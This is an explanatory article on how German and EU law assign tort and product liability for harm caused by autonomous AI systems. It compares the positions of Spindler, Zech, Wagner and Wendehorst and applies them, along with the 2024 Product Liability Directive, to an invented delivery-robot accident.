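# Gerald Spindler, Herbert Zech, Gerhard Wagner and Christiane Wendehorst on liability for AI

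## The four scholars and the liability rules they set out to change

Gerald Spindler, Herbert Zech, Gerhard Wagner and Christiane Wendehorst are private law scholars whose writings shaped the German-language debate on who should pay when an autonomous digital system, such as a self-driving car, a care robot or software that steers a machine, injures someone. The question belongs to tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm without any contract between them. Lawyers built tort law around accidents that trace back to a careless person or a badly made thing. A system that learns, or that reacts to its surroundings in ways nobody laid down, can hurt people even when nobody was careless and nothing was badly made. In the German debate, autonomy risk is the risk that a system causes harm through behaviour that neither its producer nor its operator determined in advance.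 The producer is whoever makes the system or a component of it, including software. The operator is whoever controls the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. Much of the disagreement among the four scholars is about which of the two should pay, and on what conditions.

### The scholars and their texts

Spindler came to the subject from internet and IT law. His chair covered civil, commercial and comparative law together with multimedia and telecommunications law, according to the University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. jur. Gerald Spindler*. In 2015 he asked in the journal *Computer und Recht* whether robots and self-driving cars call for new categories of liability. He wrote a chapter on the liability of users for Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, and returned to the subject in 2022, when the European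 Commission published its proposals. His last long treatment is a chapter of nearly sixty pages in a 2023 volume edited by Lohsse, Schulze and colleagues. He died on 11 September 2023, aged 62, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023). The new European directive became law a year later, so he could comment only on the drafts.

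Zech is a professor of civil law, technology law and IT law at the Humboldt University in Berlin. He wrote about strict liability and new technologies in general in 2013, before AI dominated the discussion, and in 2019 he published a chapter on the specific risks of autonomous systems. He set out his views most fully in an expert opinion published in 2020 for the Juristentag, the German lawyers' congress, which commissions such opinions on law reform and votes on resolutions.

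Wagner, also at the Humboldt University, works on private law and its economic analysis, and co-wrote a standard German textbook on tort with Hein Kötz. His main texts on AI liability are a long 2017 article on product liability for autonomous systems, the 2019 chapter "Robot Liability", and a 2021 critique of the European Parliament's draft regulation. Of the four, he most consistently starts his analysis with the producer.

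Wendehorst is a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and a former president of the European Law Institute, a network that drafts model rules. She published an article on strict liability for AI and other emerging technologies in 2020, and a chapter in 2023 on whether product liability or operator liability is the better approach. Her written statement to the legal affairs committee on the German reform bill of 2026 is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026), which makes her the only one of the four whose views on the bill are part of the parliamentary record.

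### Three bases of liability, and what autonomy does to them

German law gives an injured person three main ways to claim compensation from someone else, and she can pursue them at the same time. After a car accident, for example, she may have claims against the driver, the person who runs the car and the company that built it.

The general rule is fault liability. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, whether intentionally or negligently, must compensate the harm. Negligence means failing to take the care that ordinary dealings require. The courts have developed many duties from this, on the principle that whoever creates or maintains a source of danger must take reasonable precautions against it. Someone who runs a machine, for example, must choose it sensibly, maintain it and monitor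 it.

This rule is hard to apply to autonomy risk because people can only take precautions against what a careful person could foresee. Lohsse and colleagues write in their introduction that a self-learning system may do things that are not necessarily predictable. If a human courier runs somebody over, a court can ask whether the courier was paying attention, but if a robot does it, the court has to consider the people who bought, supervised or programmed the robot, and they may all have taken reasonable care.

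Under the EU product liability directive of 25 July 1985, which Germany implemented in 1989, a producer is liable for harm that its defective product causes, even if the producer was not at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may legitimately expect, considering its presentation, its foreseeable use and the time when the producer put it into circulation.

Each part of that definition is harder to apply to an autonomous system. Safety expectations need a standard of comparison, and it is not obvious what that should be. Suppose a driving system causes far fewer accidents than human drivers do, but occasionally hits somebody whom any human would have seen. Whether it counts as defective depends on whether its overall record or the single manoeuvre is compared with human driving. The 1985 directive also judged a product as of the moment it entered circulation,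 and a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist then, or that nobody could have discovered it in the state of science at the time. These timing rules are a poor fit for a machine whose software changes every month. It was also disputed whether software on its own was a product, since the directive covered "movables" and its drafters were thinking of physical goods. Lohsse and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose coding mistake makes a connected device cause damage. Under the old text, it was unclear whether the programmer was liable as a producer.

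Better drafting does not solve a more basic problem. The same editors point out that many risks depend on how, and how much, people use AI and can hardly be traced to a defect. A system can be as safe as people are entitled to expect and still occasionally injure someone.

That leaves strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), which is liability for harm from a source of danger, without proof of fault or of a defect. It arose in response to machines such as the steam train, the textbook example, whose sparks set fire to fields and forests along the track. Legislators later added cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations. The model for most of the AI debate is the keeper (*Halter*) of a motor vehicle, the person who runs it for their own account. If somebody is injured in the operation of the vehicle, the keeper must pay under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, however careful they were, unless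 force majeure caused the injury. The justification is that the keeper exposes others to a danger and benefits from it, and this applies quite naturally to AI. Lohsse and colleagues highly doubt an operator's objection that a learning system behaved unpredictably, because the operator created the increased risk by continuously running the system and profited from doing so.

In principle, strict liability copes with autonomy risk rather well, but in Germany it exists only where a statute provides for it. Courts do not extend the existing statutes by analogy to new dangers, and no statute covers autonomous systems as such. Legislation also tends to arrive late. Electric scooters have been legal on German roads since 2019, but the Road Traffic Act's exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour kept them outside keeper liability. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, put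 a government bill to change this on its agenda only in 2026, with a vote planned for 9 July, as Hausding (2026) reported in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*. A general clause for dangerous technology would avoid the wait but make the law less certain. Lohsse and colleagues worry that it might cover every use of AI in a smartphone.

### The debate and the legislation, 2017 to 2026

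The legislative process began on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Academic discussion and lawmaking then developed closely together. A colloquium on liability for robots and the Internet of Things was held in Münster on 12 and 13 April 2018, and its papers were published in 2019 in a volume with chapters by Wagner, Spindler and Zech. One of the three editors, Dirk Staudenmayer, headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department. Wagner's chapter is in the part on traditional liability requirements, where the producer was the central figure. Spindler wrote on users and strict liability, and Zech on the form that liability should take. The editors thought that adjusting familiar concepts would probably be enough, but that no single one would suffice.

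Meanwhile the Commission had set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies with two branches. One dealt with the interpretation and possible revision of the product liability directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation (hereafter "the expert group"), looked at liability as a whole. CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists fifteen members, among them Spindler and Wendehorst. The group reported in late 2019. Its recommendations included strict liability for operating AI-driven robots in public spaces, and it saw no need to give autonomous systems legal personality. It also distinguished the frontend operator, who decides on the system's use, from the backend operator, who continuously supplies its updates, data and support.

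The report shows what fifteen lawyers from a dozen or so countries could all accept. People sometimes cite it as Spindler's or Wendehorst's own position, but only the work each of them wrote alone can establish that.

Two documents advanced the discussion in 2020. In his opinion for the 73rd Juristentag, Zech examined whether the decisions of digital autonomous systems call for rules on responsibility and liability. On 20 October, the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The Parliament cannot introduce legislation, so the draft was formally a request to the Commission, but it gave the scholars a specific text to debate.

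The pandemic delayed the Juristentag, so it did not debate Zech's opinion until September 2022, in Bonn. The proceedings list three speakers in the civil law section, which also voted on resolutions. Two came from industry: Renata Jungo Brüngger, a board member at Mercedes-Benz, and Ina Ebert of the reinsurer Munich Re. The third was the Passau law professor Thomas Riehm.

On 28 September 2022, within days of that meeting, the Commission proposed a new product liability directive and an AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Neither followed the Parliament's call to make operators strictly liable. The 2023 Münster volume responds to both proposals and includes a chapter each by Spindler, Wendehorst and Zech, but none by Wagner. None of these forums brought all four together. Spindler comes closest to linking the others, since he took part in both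 Münster volumes and in the expert group.

Only one of the proposals became law. The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) on 23 October 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. EU law therefore covers the producer of a defective AI system but has no special liability rule for its operator. An injured person in Germany who sues the operator must still rely on section 823 and any strict liability statutes that apply.

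The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, which would have left one day when neither the old directive nor the new one applied. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates*, published in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union in May 2026, corrected the date.

Germany took nearly all of the two years it had for transposition. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), replaces the 1989 act entirely. It had its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and the committee hearing with Wendehorst's statement followed on 13 April. The final vote was scheduled for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des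 Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That week, the governing coalition announced in a press statement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the Bundestag had passed the bill.

The new rules apply from 9 December 2026. As Nicolas (2026) explained in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, they treat software as a product however the supplier delivers it. They also take into account that producers can still influence a product through updates after selling it. Free software developed outside any business activity remains exempt. The 1989 act still applies to products that reached the market by 8 December 2026, so German courts will apply both regimes for years.

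### An invented case: the delivery robot

The differences between the four are easier to see on a single set of facts. The following case is invented.

A firm delivers parcels with small self-driving robots that travel on city pavements. The robots' producer updates their software remotely. One robot turns into the path of a pedestrian and knocks her down. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain and suffering come to 20,000 euros. The firm had followed the operating instructions and kept the robot in good repair. The producer had tested the software, including the latest update. Engineers examine the robot afterwards and find nothing evidently wrong with it, and nobody can say why it turned when it did.

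In the expert group's terms, the firm is the frontend operator, and the producer is also a backend operator because of the updates. The case also assumes that the robot falls outside the keeper liability of the Road Traffic Act. If that liability applied, the pedestrian could claim from the keeper, which would largely settle the case.

On these facts, her claim looks weak on all three grounds. Under section 823 she would have to identify something that the firm or the producer carelessly did or failed to do, and there is no obvious candidate. Product liability requires a defect, whether the robot came onto the market under the old act or the new one, and so far she can show only that the robot made an unexplained turn. No strict liability statute applies. Unless the rules of proof make her case easier to establish, she will probably get nothing from either company.

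## Strict liability for operators or for producers

If a strict liability statute covered delivery robots, the pedestrian would have a good claim to her 20,000 euros. The four scholars disagree about whether lawmakers should enact one, which machines it should cover, and whether the delivery firm or the producer should pay.

### The expert group's two operators

In 2019 the expert group recommended strict liability for technologies that are operated in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. It had vehicles and drones in mind, and thought strict liability was less likely to suit smart home appliances. It proposed that the operator be liable, for the same reason that the keeper of a car is liable.

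With an autonomous machine, however, several parties may control the risk. The owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination, while another company maintains the software that decides when to brake. Wendehorst developed the distinction between frontend and backend operators to deal with this and brought it into the group's work, as she recounts in her chapter in Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022), *Responsible AI Liability Schemes*. If there are both, the group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever has more control over the risks of the operation. The more autonomous the system, the more likely the backend operator is to have more control.

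That test could leave a victim guessing whom to sue, so Wendehorst argued in 2020 that the legislator should ideally decide in advance who is liable. For self-driving cars that need no human ready to take over, for example, the law could name the provider that runs the system and enters the vehicle in the national register. The provider would take out the insurance and pass on the premiums through its fees.

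There is still a serious case for holding the frontend operator strictly liable. Wendehorst compares two owners of the same autonomous car, one who commutes in it daily and one who drives to the shops once a week. The commuter exposes other people to many times the risk, and the producer cannot control that. A special rule making the producer strictly liable for AI would also split the existing system, because almost all strict liability regimes in European countries apply to the owner or long-term user of a device.

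The European Parliament adopted the distinction in its 2020 draft. The draft named operators as the responsible parties, but Zech writes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation* that the responsibility of producers was "not conclusively clarified". This was partly because the draft covered a backend operator only if the product liability directive did not already cover its liability. A company that had built a robot and kept updating it could therefore have escaped the stricter regime by arguing that it was a producer.

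### Wagner's case for the producer

Wagner starts by asking who can prevent the accident. With a conventional car, it is mostly the driver, who can slow down or check the road again. With an autonomous system, the producer determines in advance, through design, training and testing, how the machine will respond to a child on the road, while the user decides whether to switch it on. Wagner argues that because control has shifted from user to producer, liability should too. In his papers of 2019 and 2021, he therefore places liability primarily on the producer and opposes a new general strict liability for operators.

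He regards the backend operator as a producer under another name. Wendehorst's account gives this objection some support, because she says the producer should count as the backend operator in doubtful cases, particularly where devices have no official register. But the name matters, because product liability makes a producer liable only for defects, whereas the expert group's scheme makes a backend operator liable even without a defect. Calling the company a producer does not explain why it should be liable only for defects.

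Wagner's other main objection is that AI does not make a machine such as a lawnmower more dangerous to run. German law does not impose strict liability on someone who runs an ordinary lawnmower, and it is hard to see why the owner should face stricter liability after replacing it with one that steers itself, perhaps more safely. Car keepers, by contrast, are already strictly liable, and Wagner would leave that rule in place.

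The lawnmower example counts against basing strict liability only on whether a machine contains AI. As Wendehorst concludes, a heavy machine moving among pedestrians may warrant strict liability whether or not it contains AI.

Wagner does not rule out strict liability for producers, and his argument from control leads naturally towards it. A producer that paid for every accident, whether or not the product was defective, would have a reason to make every improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented. But it would have much less influence over how often people use the machine. It could add the expected cost of accidents to the price, but the commuter and the weekly shopper would pay the same unless it charged by the kilometre. This limited influence over use is probably the best reply the expert group could make to Wagner. Wendehorst considered the same arguments, called the contest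 a tie, and turned to legal certainty, coherence and practicality to decide it.

Wagner also considers attributing a system's misconduct to its operator, much as an employer answers for employees. The operator would be liable only when the machine did something that would count as misconduct in a person. In Germany, the effect would depend heavily on which existing rule served as the model. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can escape liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Under section 278, someone who uses helpers to perform a contract answers for their fault and has no such defence. A pedestrian has no contract with the delivery firm, so copying section 831 unchanged might help her very little.

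When the Commission published its two proposals in 2022, Wagner (2022) wrote that the significance of the product liability reform "can hardly be overestimated". That reform was the more important of the two drafts for someone who, like Wagner, would place liability primarily on producers.

### Zech and technology that nobody fully understands

Zech distinguishes the risks of robotics, learning and networking. Robotics lets software act physically, so a bad decision can injure someone as well as corrupt a file. Learning makes behaviour harder to predict and to explain afterwards. Networked systems can cause harm through their interaction, without any one of them being the obvious cause. A delivery robot that learns from its journeys and takes map data from another company combines all three risks.

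He argues for strict liability because courts often cannot know what a careful person would have done with a new technology. Fault liability steers behaviour through a standard of care, which a court cannot apply without that knowledge. The people who build and run the machines know more, or could find out, and strict liability gives them a reason to find out.

Suppose an extra sensor would cost a producer 100,000 euros and prevent accidents costing 150,000 euros, but nobody has yet studied it and no competitor fits one. Under fault liability, the producer can follow industry practice and will probably pay nothing for the accidents, so it has little reason to investigate. Under strict liability, it pays for the accidents even if it is not at fault, so it would save 50,000 euros by investigating and fitting the sensor. If no precaution worked well enough, strict liability would give it a reason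 to hold the product back or restrict its use.

This reasoning applies to anyone who can influence the risk. The producer can improve the software, and the operator can keep the robot off crowded pavements. Zech would therefore make both strictly liable, whereas Wagner chooses between them.

Strict liability still requires the victim to show what caused the harm, which is difficult when devices are networked. Wendehorst offers a partial answer. If a smart watering system floods a house, the fault may lie in the system, in a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or in weather data from a third company, but the water plainly came from the pipes. If the party responsible for the watering system is strictly liable, the victim can claim from that party, which can then pursue the others. This works where one device visibly does the damage. Where nobody can sensibly allocate control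 over the risk, Zech suggests collective insurance instead.

### Wendehorst's matching of risks to liability

Wendehorst argued in 2020 for narrower strict liability, covering only physical risks, by which she means death, personal injury and damage to property. Her definition includes damage to data and digital systems, and psychological harm that amounts to a recognised illness.

Wendehorst leaves out other losses because strict liability requires little more than causation. She imagines recruitment software that advises an employer against a candidate. The advice is sound and involves no discrimination, but the candidate misses out on the job and its salary. Under the Parliament's draft, which extended to significant immaterial harm resulting in economic loss, the candidate could have claimed full compensation if the software counted as high-risk. People have no general duty to spare each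 other such losses, so liability requires some further ground, such as a breach of the rules against discrimination. Wendehorst considers these social risks possibly the most important ones that AI poses, but she thinks strict liability is the wrong instrument for them.

Even some physical harm falls outside her scheme. Flooding is a typical risk of watering systems, so strict liability should cover the damage when a system floods the premises. It should also cover a burglary made possible by hacking the system, since hacking is a general risk of connected devices and the victim will often never identify the hacker. But if someone cuts a finger on a sharp edge of the handle, the injury is unrelated to the reason for making watering systems subject to strict liability, so the injured person would have to rely on fault or product liability.

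Medical software that recommends a treatment is a harder case, because a doctor makes the final decision. Wendehorst compares the software to a thermometer that shows a normal temperature when the patient has a fever of 41 degrees. The wrong reading comes from the way the device functions, and she would in principle include such cases. She would give the producer a defence if relying on the recommendation was entirely unreasonable and the producer did not have to expect that use. She would exclude a mistaken article in an online medical journal, which she sees as equivalent to a printed book.

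Wendehorst has in mind strict liability for fairly large machines, with a certain minimum weight and speed, that move outside confined areas where they may endanger many people. Her examples from 2020 are delivery robots, large cleaning robots and big lawnmowers in public spaces. In her 2022 chapter, she argues for excluding small robot vacuum cleaners because they rarely cause serious harm by themselves, and when they do, someone has usually used them badly or the machine is defective. For example, a retirement home might let one roam among elderly residents. Strict liability for the home might be acceptable, but the same rule would force millions of businesses to insure their office vacuum cleaners, and she thinks only the insurance industry would gain.

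For the same reason, Wendehorst warns in Voeneky and colleagues against borrowing the list of high-risk systems from AI safety law. The draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI safety, could classify a toy vehicle or a vacuum cleaner as high-risk because it needed careful testing before sale, even if it was quite harmless afterwards. A study that the European Parliament published in July 2025 nevertheless called for a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Wendehorst's objection to the draft list would be a reasonable starting point for judging that proposal.

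Wendehorst agrees with Wagner that the presence of AI is a poor criterion for strict liability, since it hardly matters to a person run over by a vehicle whether a human or an AI was steering. But she would resolve the inconsistency by extending strict liability to large cleaning machines, lawnmowers and delivery vehicles in public spaces even when a human drives them.

In 2020 Wendehorst argued that who should be strictly liable depends on the type of device. For cars and larger drones, where most European countries already hold the owner or long-term user strictly liable, she would start from the existing rule and let the legislator shift liability to the backend operator at high levels of automation. For new kinds of device she preferred the backend operator or the producer, who largely control the risks specific to AI. She also argued that private owners could hardly be expected to keep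 checking the list of high-risk systems and adjusting their insurance, since the Parliament wanted the Commission to review the list at least every six months. She insisted that consumers should never face this liability as frontend operators.

At the end of that analysis she doubted whether a separate strict liability regime was worth the effort. She suggested that a small change to product liability might achieve the same result with less disruption. Victims would not have to prove a defect when the harm looked specific to AI. She thought the main benefit of a new regime would be symbolic, in that it could strengthen public trust and end the uncertainty in national debates.

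By 2022 Wendehorst was treating these options as parts of one system. Her chapter combines strict operator liability for devices with a high physical risk and easier product liability claims, and adds liability of businesses and public authorities for the AI they use in place of human helpers. This last part resembles Wagner's idea of attributing misconduct. If a human cleaner knocks over a passer-by, the cleaner or the employer will usually be liable for fault, but if a cleaning robot does so, possibly nobody will be liable. A modest reform would treat the robot like a human employee under each country's existing law. She also sets out a bolder version, in which the business is liable whenever its AI falls short of the standard reasonably expected of it, whatever the reason. That version would avoid the weakness of section 831, because careful selection would no longer be an excuse.

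### Spindler's call for a stricter model

It is harder to tell whether Spindler favours strict liability for operators or for producers. Neither the question he asked in 2015 nor the subject of his 2019 chapter commits him to an answer. In a January 2023 paper on the Commission's proposals, he argued for a stricter model. This does not establish that he had changed his mind since 2015, because he was responding to two drafts that did not make operators strictly liable, and he could have found them too weak even if he thought existing law worked tolerably well.

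### The delivery robot under the four approaches

The robot that knocked down the pedestrian and put her in hospital was moving in a public place and was heavy enough to cause significant harm, so it would probably meet the expert group's conditions for strict liability. It is less clear whether the delivery firm or the producer would have to pay. The firm chose the streets and the hours, while the producer supplied the updates and shaped the robot's reactions. Since the accident came from an unexplained turn, the producer seems to have had more control over the relevant risk and, as backend operator, would be liable.

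Wagner would also direct the claim at the producer, but under present product liability the pedestrian would still have to prove a defect. The unexplained turn would be enough only if the legislator went further and made producers strictly liable. She could also claim against the delivery firm if the law attributed the robot's misconduct to it. A human courier who swerved into a pedestrian for no reason would normally be careless, so the firm would be liable, unless the law let it avoid liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the robot properly.

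Under Zech's approach both companies would be strictly liable, and the pedestrian would not have to work out which of them could have prevented the turn. In 2020 Wendehorst named delivery robots as candidates for strict liability and, for new kinds of device, preferred to hold the producer or backend operator liable. Under her combined system of 2022, the pedestrian could also claim against the delivery firm. Spindler's call for a stricter model suggests some sympathy for the pedestrian's claim, but not which company he would have held liable.

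In Wendehorst's view, the pedestrian would lose the easier product liability claim if she had tripped over the robot while it was standing switched off on the pavement, because the accident would have had nothing to do with AI. She would then have to show that the robot was defective or that somebody had carelessly left it in her way.

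## Proving a defect, fault and causation

A victim who relies on fault or product liability must prove carelessness or a defect, and that it caused her injury. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the operation of the machine caused her injury. The pedestrian can do this easily because the robot ran into her. It would be harder for her to prove that a programming mistake caused the injury if nobody has found the mistake.

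In claims against producers, fault and defect are closely related. Wagner (2017), in *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme*, argued that the concept of defect incorporates the producer's duties of care. A product is badly designed if its producer took too little care over the design, and the same applies to inadequate instructions. Product liability goes beyond fault only for manufacturing defects, where individual items come out wrong despite the best quality control, and Wagner thought even that difference was very small. In practice, these lawsuits are decided by whether the product was defective, and for an autonomous system the answer depends on what the court compares it with.

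### Wagner's system-oriented test of defect

Wagner rejects the obvious test for a defect, comparing the machine with a careful human. In the 2017 article he cited figures showing that human error contributes to 94 per cent of road accidents in the United States, and that driver error causes about 66 per cent of accidents with injuries in Germany. If every accident that an attentive driver would have avoided proved a defect, the producer would be liable for the mistakes peculiar to the machine, with no allowance for the accidents it prevented.

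Comparing the system with a rival program raises a different problem. In the following invented example, three producers each have a fleet of delivery robots that covers ten million kilometres a year. Human couriers would injure 40 people over the same distance.

| Fleet | People injured per year |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 30 |

If a product is defective whenever its program falls short of the best one, B and C must pay for all 42 of their accidents, although B's robots are almost as safe as A's and even C's are safer than the couriers. A avoids liability only until a competitor's robots cause fewer than ten accidents. Asking whether a rival program would have avoided the particular accident does not solve the problem, because different programs fail in different situations. B's robots would presumably have avoided some of A's ten accidents, so even A, the safest producer, would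 be liable for those.

In the 2017 article and the 2019 chapter "Robot Liability", Wagner proposes judging the system as a whole. The court asks whether the fleet causes too many accidents compared with what its producer could reasonably have achieved. This means weighing costs and benefits, because no product can be absolutely safe at an affordable price. Suppose each injury costs 20,000 euros. If C could prevent 15 injuries a year with a detection system costing 200,000 euros a year, it would avoid 300,000 euros of harm, so its present design is defective. B's design would not be defective if B had to spend 500,000 euros to prevent two injuries, which together cost 40,000 euros.

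This seems a sensible way to judge a design, but it is hard for the victim to use. She needs the accident records of the whole fleet, which the producer holds, and an expert who can say what a safer design would have cost. There may also be too few accidents to prove anything. The difference between ten injuries and twelve could easily be due to chance, and a producer that updates its software every month arguably has a new system each time, whose accidents would have to be counted separately.

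### Logging and reversed burdens

Lawmakers can ease proof in two main ways. They can create a presumption, which lets the court infer a fact from other proven facts unless the defendant rebuts it, or reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must disprove the fact from the start. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposes both, along with a rule for suppliers who work together. The group kept the general principle that victims must prove what caused their harm, but wanted exceptions with fairly specific conditions.

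| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Logged data are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them | The court presumes the fact that the data would have helped to prove |
| The defendant broke a statutory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defendant must disprove causation, fault or the defect |
| The technology caused the harm, but proving the required level of safety or a failure to meet it would be disproportionately difficult or costly | The producer must disprove the defect |
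| The technology caused the harm, but proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult and costly | The defendant must disprove fault |
| One part of a jointly supplied system caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, but the victim cannot tell which part | All the suppliers are jointly liable |

The first row is based on a duty to build logging into a product. The group wanted this duty to apply where records are typically essential for reconstructing an accident and the cost and the effect on privacy are proportionate. Self-driving cars would need logs, but a talking doll with AI would not, because its log would have to include a child's conversations. The report describes a collision between two self-driving cars that should have negotiated which went first. If the owner of one refuses to release its data, the court presumes that her car signalled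 the other to go and then went itself. If her car never recorded the data, she still has to pay, but she can recover the money from its producer.

For causation, the group preferred weighing factors, including how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm and how well anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it. In one of its examples, which is very close to the pedestrian's case, a retailer's delivery robot injures somebody in the street. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. But a hacker may also have interfered with it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have hit it. If the causes on the retailer's side are together significantly more likely than the others, the retailer must prove that none of them triggered the accident. The victim does not have to prove which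 of those three causes was responsible.

In 2019 Wagner was more inclined to wait. He thought accidents involving robots might be easier to reconstruct than those involving humans, because digital systems record what they do. Lawmakers should first see whether recorded data solved the problem, he argued, with a reversal of the burden of proof as a fallback. This was reasonable, but a recording helps only a victim who can obtain it and have it interpreted. By 2022 Wagner supported a duty to disclose evidence, because an injured person typically cannot access and analyse the program.

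He also saw a limit to the fallback. Reversing the burden of proving a defect works for a closed product, whose hardware and software come from one company as a package, because the victim knows whom to sue and the company has the information. With an unbundled product, the owner buys the machine and the software that controls it from different suppliers, much as people do with computers. Even if the burden is reversed, the victim still does not know whose product caused the accident. Each supplier will blame the other's product, and either may be right.

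The expert group's proposal in the last row of the table addresses part of this problem. It would cover suppliers who market their components together or design them specifically for each other. In the report's example, a smart alarm fails during a burglary, and the owner can sue the companies behind the alarm, the smart home system and the underlying platform together. The proposal would not cover an internet provider with no special connection to those companies. It also would not cover the developer of independent software that the owner chose herself, so Wagner's objection still applies in that case.

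### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability would have left the conditions of liability to national law and changed only the rules of evidence for fault-based claims. A person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had injured her would first have had to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible and make proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court could then have ordered the provider (roughly, the producer) or a professional user to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the defendant proved that it had taken the required care.

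A second presumption concerned only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's behaviour. Suppose a producer trains a robot on data that contain hardly any wheelchair users, and the robot runs into one. The claimant would have had to prove that the producer breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, that the robot's behaviour injured her, and that the poor data were reasonably likely to have influenced that behaviour. The court would then have presumed that they did, and the producer could have responded with evidence that something else, such as a broken sensor, was responsible. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered this link excessively difficult to prove.

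A defendant that withheld evidence might be presumed at fault, and this could then support the presumption of causation. But Wagner pointed out that the claimant would still have had to prove that the system caused the harm. He expected the rules to help little in claims against users. Users' main duties under the draft AI Act were to follow the instructions, monitor the system and feed it suitable data, so the presumption would have posed no risk to a user who did these things.

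### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The directive that the EU did adopt begins with a similar rule on disclosure, but it covers all products and concerns defects. A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the producer to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect confidential information. The court can also require the producer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log file. The producer can request evidence from the claimant too, if it shows that it needs that evidence for its defence.

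The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The producer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

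Once there is a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties of proof after disclosure, particularly for technical or scientific reasons, she only has to show that a defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of them she could not prove. According to the recitals, she need not explain how an AI system works or why its characteristics make proof harder. The producer can rebut all of these presumptions.

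In the introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), Clemens Danda reports broad agreement among the contributors that the new rules on disclosure and proof create uncertainty, although some of these rules follow existing national law.

### Substitute for strict liability or supplement to it

Wagner welcomed most of these rules in draft. He thought the disclosure duty struck an adequate balance, and that the presumption from an obvious malfunction would be especially useful when a digital product does not do what its software was meant to do. He wanted to delete the rule for complex cases, asking what grounds remain for calling a product defective if it has neither malfunctioned nor broken any safety rule and its producer has disclosed everything. He also complained that the draft required the claimant to show that the product had "contributed" to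 the damage, which seemed to mean proving causation before the court could presume it. The adopted text drops that requirement but keeps the rule for complex cases. It is unclear from his 2022 article whether this change would have satisfied him.

Wagner was much less enthusiastic about the AI liability proposal, since it largely repeated the product liability rules in more complicated language. He saw some use for it where product liability does not apply, for example if a self-driving car damages a commercial van or if software violates someone's personality rights. He sees easier proof as a substitute for strict liability at present. He would consider making producers liable without a defect in a future dominated by AI, but did not think the technology of 2022 justified it.

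Spindler (2023), in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, came to a different conclusion. He thought the AI liability proposal mainly made causation easier to prove and otherwise relied on national law. His call for a stricter model suggests that he considered presumptions insufficient. He was also more concerned about disclosure than Wagner, who saw no danger of importing American pre-trial discovery, in which the parties can demand large quantities of each other's documents. Wagner listed Spindler's 2022 article as dissenting on this point. Spindler's support for stricter liability is fairly consistent with his concern about disclosure, because a victim who has to prove less needs fewer of the producer's documents.

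Wendehorst's explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) appeared shortly before the Commission published its proposals, so it does not assess their final wording. *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, by Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, also predates the proposals, and Wendehorst was only one of its seven authors. In her own work, the small change to product liability that she suggested in 2020 might have been a substitute for a separate strict liability regime, while easier proof supplemented strict liability in her combined system of 2022.

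Zech's *Risiken digitaler Systeme* (2020) and his opinion for the Juristentag predate the Commission's proposals, so he does not assess these presumptions in either. His reasoning suggests that he would treat them as a supplement at most, because presuming that a defendant breached an unknown standard of care does not help to discover what that standard is.

### The delivery robot under the 2024 directive

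Suppose the robot that hit the pedestrian came onto the market after 8 December 2026. She sues the producer and says the robot turned into her path for no visible reason. That should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order the producer to disclose the robot's sensor data, the tests of the latest update and reports of similar accidents. If the producer withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect.

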